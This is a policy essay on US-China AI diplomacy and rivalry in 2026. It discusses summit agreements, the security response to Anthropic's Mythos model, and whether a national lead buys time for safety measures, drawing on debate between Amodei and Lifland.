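MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argued in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* that the security concerns raised by Mythos called for a new official dialogue between the United States and China. Brookings reports that after that summit Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, announced plans for a protocol to keep advanced models away from "nonstate actors", and China confirmed the dialogue. In September the two presidents agreed to set up a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. By November Bessent expected the countries to share methods for testing models before release (*US-China AI cooperation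 and competition* (2026)).

On 19 November Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Biden and Xi had made a narrower agreement in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

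These steps show that rivals can start to build safety institutions, but none requires either country to slow down. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, neither government had said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). That same week, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips. At the summit, Xi called for keeping AI under human control, while Trump opposed global regulation (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

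Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell, told ABC News in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe but value AI too highly for "aggressive action together", and the record so far supports her.

### Mythos and the argument from China

Because Anthropic, an American company, built Mythos, officials could hardly describe the problem as falling behind a rival. They saw it as a weakness in software that banks and hospitals use every day. Bessent and Jerome Powell, the outgoing head of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting to warn the heads of Wall Street firms (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*). The government then made testing agreements and issued Order 14409, which dealt mainly with security. A shock that was not a rival's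 achievement thus led to safety measures, as one would expect from the rivalry argument.

Competition with China still affected how strong those measures were. When Trump cancelled the first signing on 21 May, he said that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". In September, House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected a moratorium on AI development because "we will lose our edge to China", and said companies could regulate themselves (NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026)). House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries wanted Congress to act immediately to slow AI down.

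Trump's stated reason, China, may not have been his real one. Musk and Zuckerberg had campaigned against the order the night before, and both run companies that it would have affected. But even if China was only an excuse, Trump presumably expected it to persuade people.

Warnings about China do not always persuade lawmakers. In 2024 a website paid for by Andreessen's firm warned that California's SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI" (Transformer). The legislature passed the bill anyway, and Governor Newsom gave other reasons for his veto. In 2025 supporters of a moratorium on state AI laws warned that the United States would lose the AI race without one, but the Senate rejected the moratorium. Such warnings seem to have had more success in the White House, where only the president had to be convinced.

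The argument from rivalry begins with a country that believes it is behind, so it does not explain why Trump and Johnson, who thought the United States was ahead, also concluded that it should not slow down. Sacks drew much the same conclusion from DeepSeek, which showed that China was close. If being behind, level or ahead can each be a reason for speed, rivalry can lead people to oppose safety rules even without a shock.

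### Does a lead buy time?

Years before ChatGPT, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) distinguished three sources of danger. Talk of a race can do harm even if nobody is racing, because it encourages people to see others as enemies and makes careful discussion harder. A real race would also tempt developers to cut corners on safety and governance, and could increase the risk of conflict. If somebody won, the winner might gain too much power. The paper analyzes possible risks and does not measure how often race language has these effects.

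Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, gives an example of the first danger. She was at a conference in Shanghai when Trump's Action Plan came out in July 2025. A Chinese participant said its opening line about a race for dominance made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails (Transformer).

The usual reply is that the leader has time to be careful. A country that is a year ahead can use some of that year for testing and still finish first, while a country level with its rival can't. Anthropic has made this case for years. Clark (2025), one of its founders, told a congressional committee that the United States must win but must also deal with the risks. ClawdBytes (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that China was willing to talk about AI safety only "because we are in the lead".

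Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, developed the argument in two essays in the autumn of 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he proposed slowing the improvement of AI models without giving up the American lead. He suggested placing independent evaluators inside companies, coordinating among democracies and then, where possible, reaching agreements with authoritarian governments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he added a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before companies could use a much more capable model to help build later ones. He also wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

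The reply works only if the lead is longer than the delay that safety requires. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress and that the American lead is "nowhere near that long". Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimates that the waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. The group wants the United States to pause as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. These estimates are very uncertain, but if Lifland is even roughly right about the time needed, the United States can't rely on its lead instead of an agreement.

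For a national lead to improve safety, a country needs an institution that makes companies use the extra time for safety, as well as one that speeds up development. A lead gives each American company time to slow down, but its American competitors can overtake it if it does. Amodei recognises this, so he wants rules for the whole industry. Anthropic would benefit from export controls that hold back its Chinese competitors, but the limits he proposes would also bind Anthropic.

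### Who decides what a shock means?

People often invoke rivalry to get something else they want. In the 1980s, DARPA's director used Japan to win money from Congress, although he doubted Japan was much of a threat. In 2017, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started a huge project to build AGI and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

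An article in Transformer argues that the story of a race to AGI misrepresents China. The country's main AI strategy does not mention AGI and focuses on spreading AI through the economy, and the government has not concentrated its computing power in one large project. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who is working on a paper on the subject with the article's writer, calls the story a "dangerous fiction". But several Chinese companies say they want to build AGI, and China could overtake the United States in military or commercial uses of AI without aiming for AGI.

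People can use the same event to argue for opposite policies. After R1, Sacks praised the end of Biden's order, while Amodei argued that the United States should tighten its export controls. ChatGPT was even more open to interpretation. Italy's regulator saw a privacy problem, British ministers first saw a way to raise productivity and later a danger, and Chinese companies saw a product to match.

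Events limit how people can frame a shock. Eisenhower's reassurances about Sputnik failed partly because a Soviet satellite was passing over Americans' heads. Once the Morris worm's author turned out to be an American student, nobody could plausibly have blamed a foreign power. It is hard to describe a rival's achievement without mentioning the rival, while the framing of a domestic achievement is more open to argument.

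Advocates can still invoke a rival later. In April 2026, an American company's model frightened the White House into thinking about security. Three months later, in July, Siskind (2026) wrote in the Washington Examiner piece *China's Sputnik moment* that today's Sputnik was an AI model trained in China.
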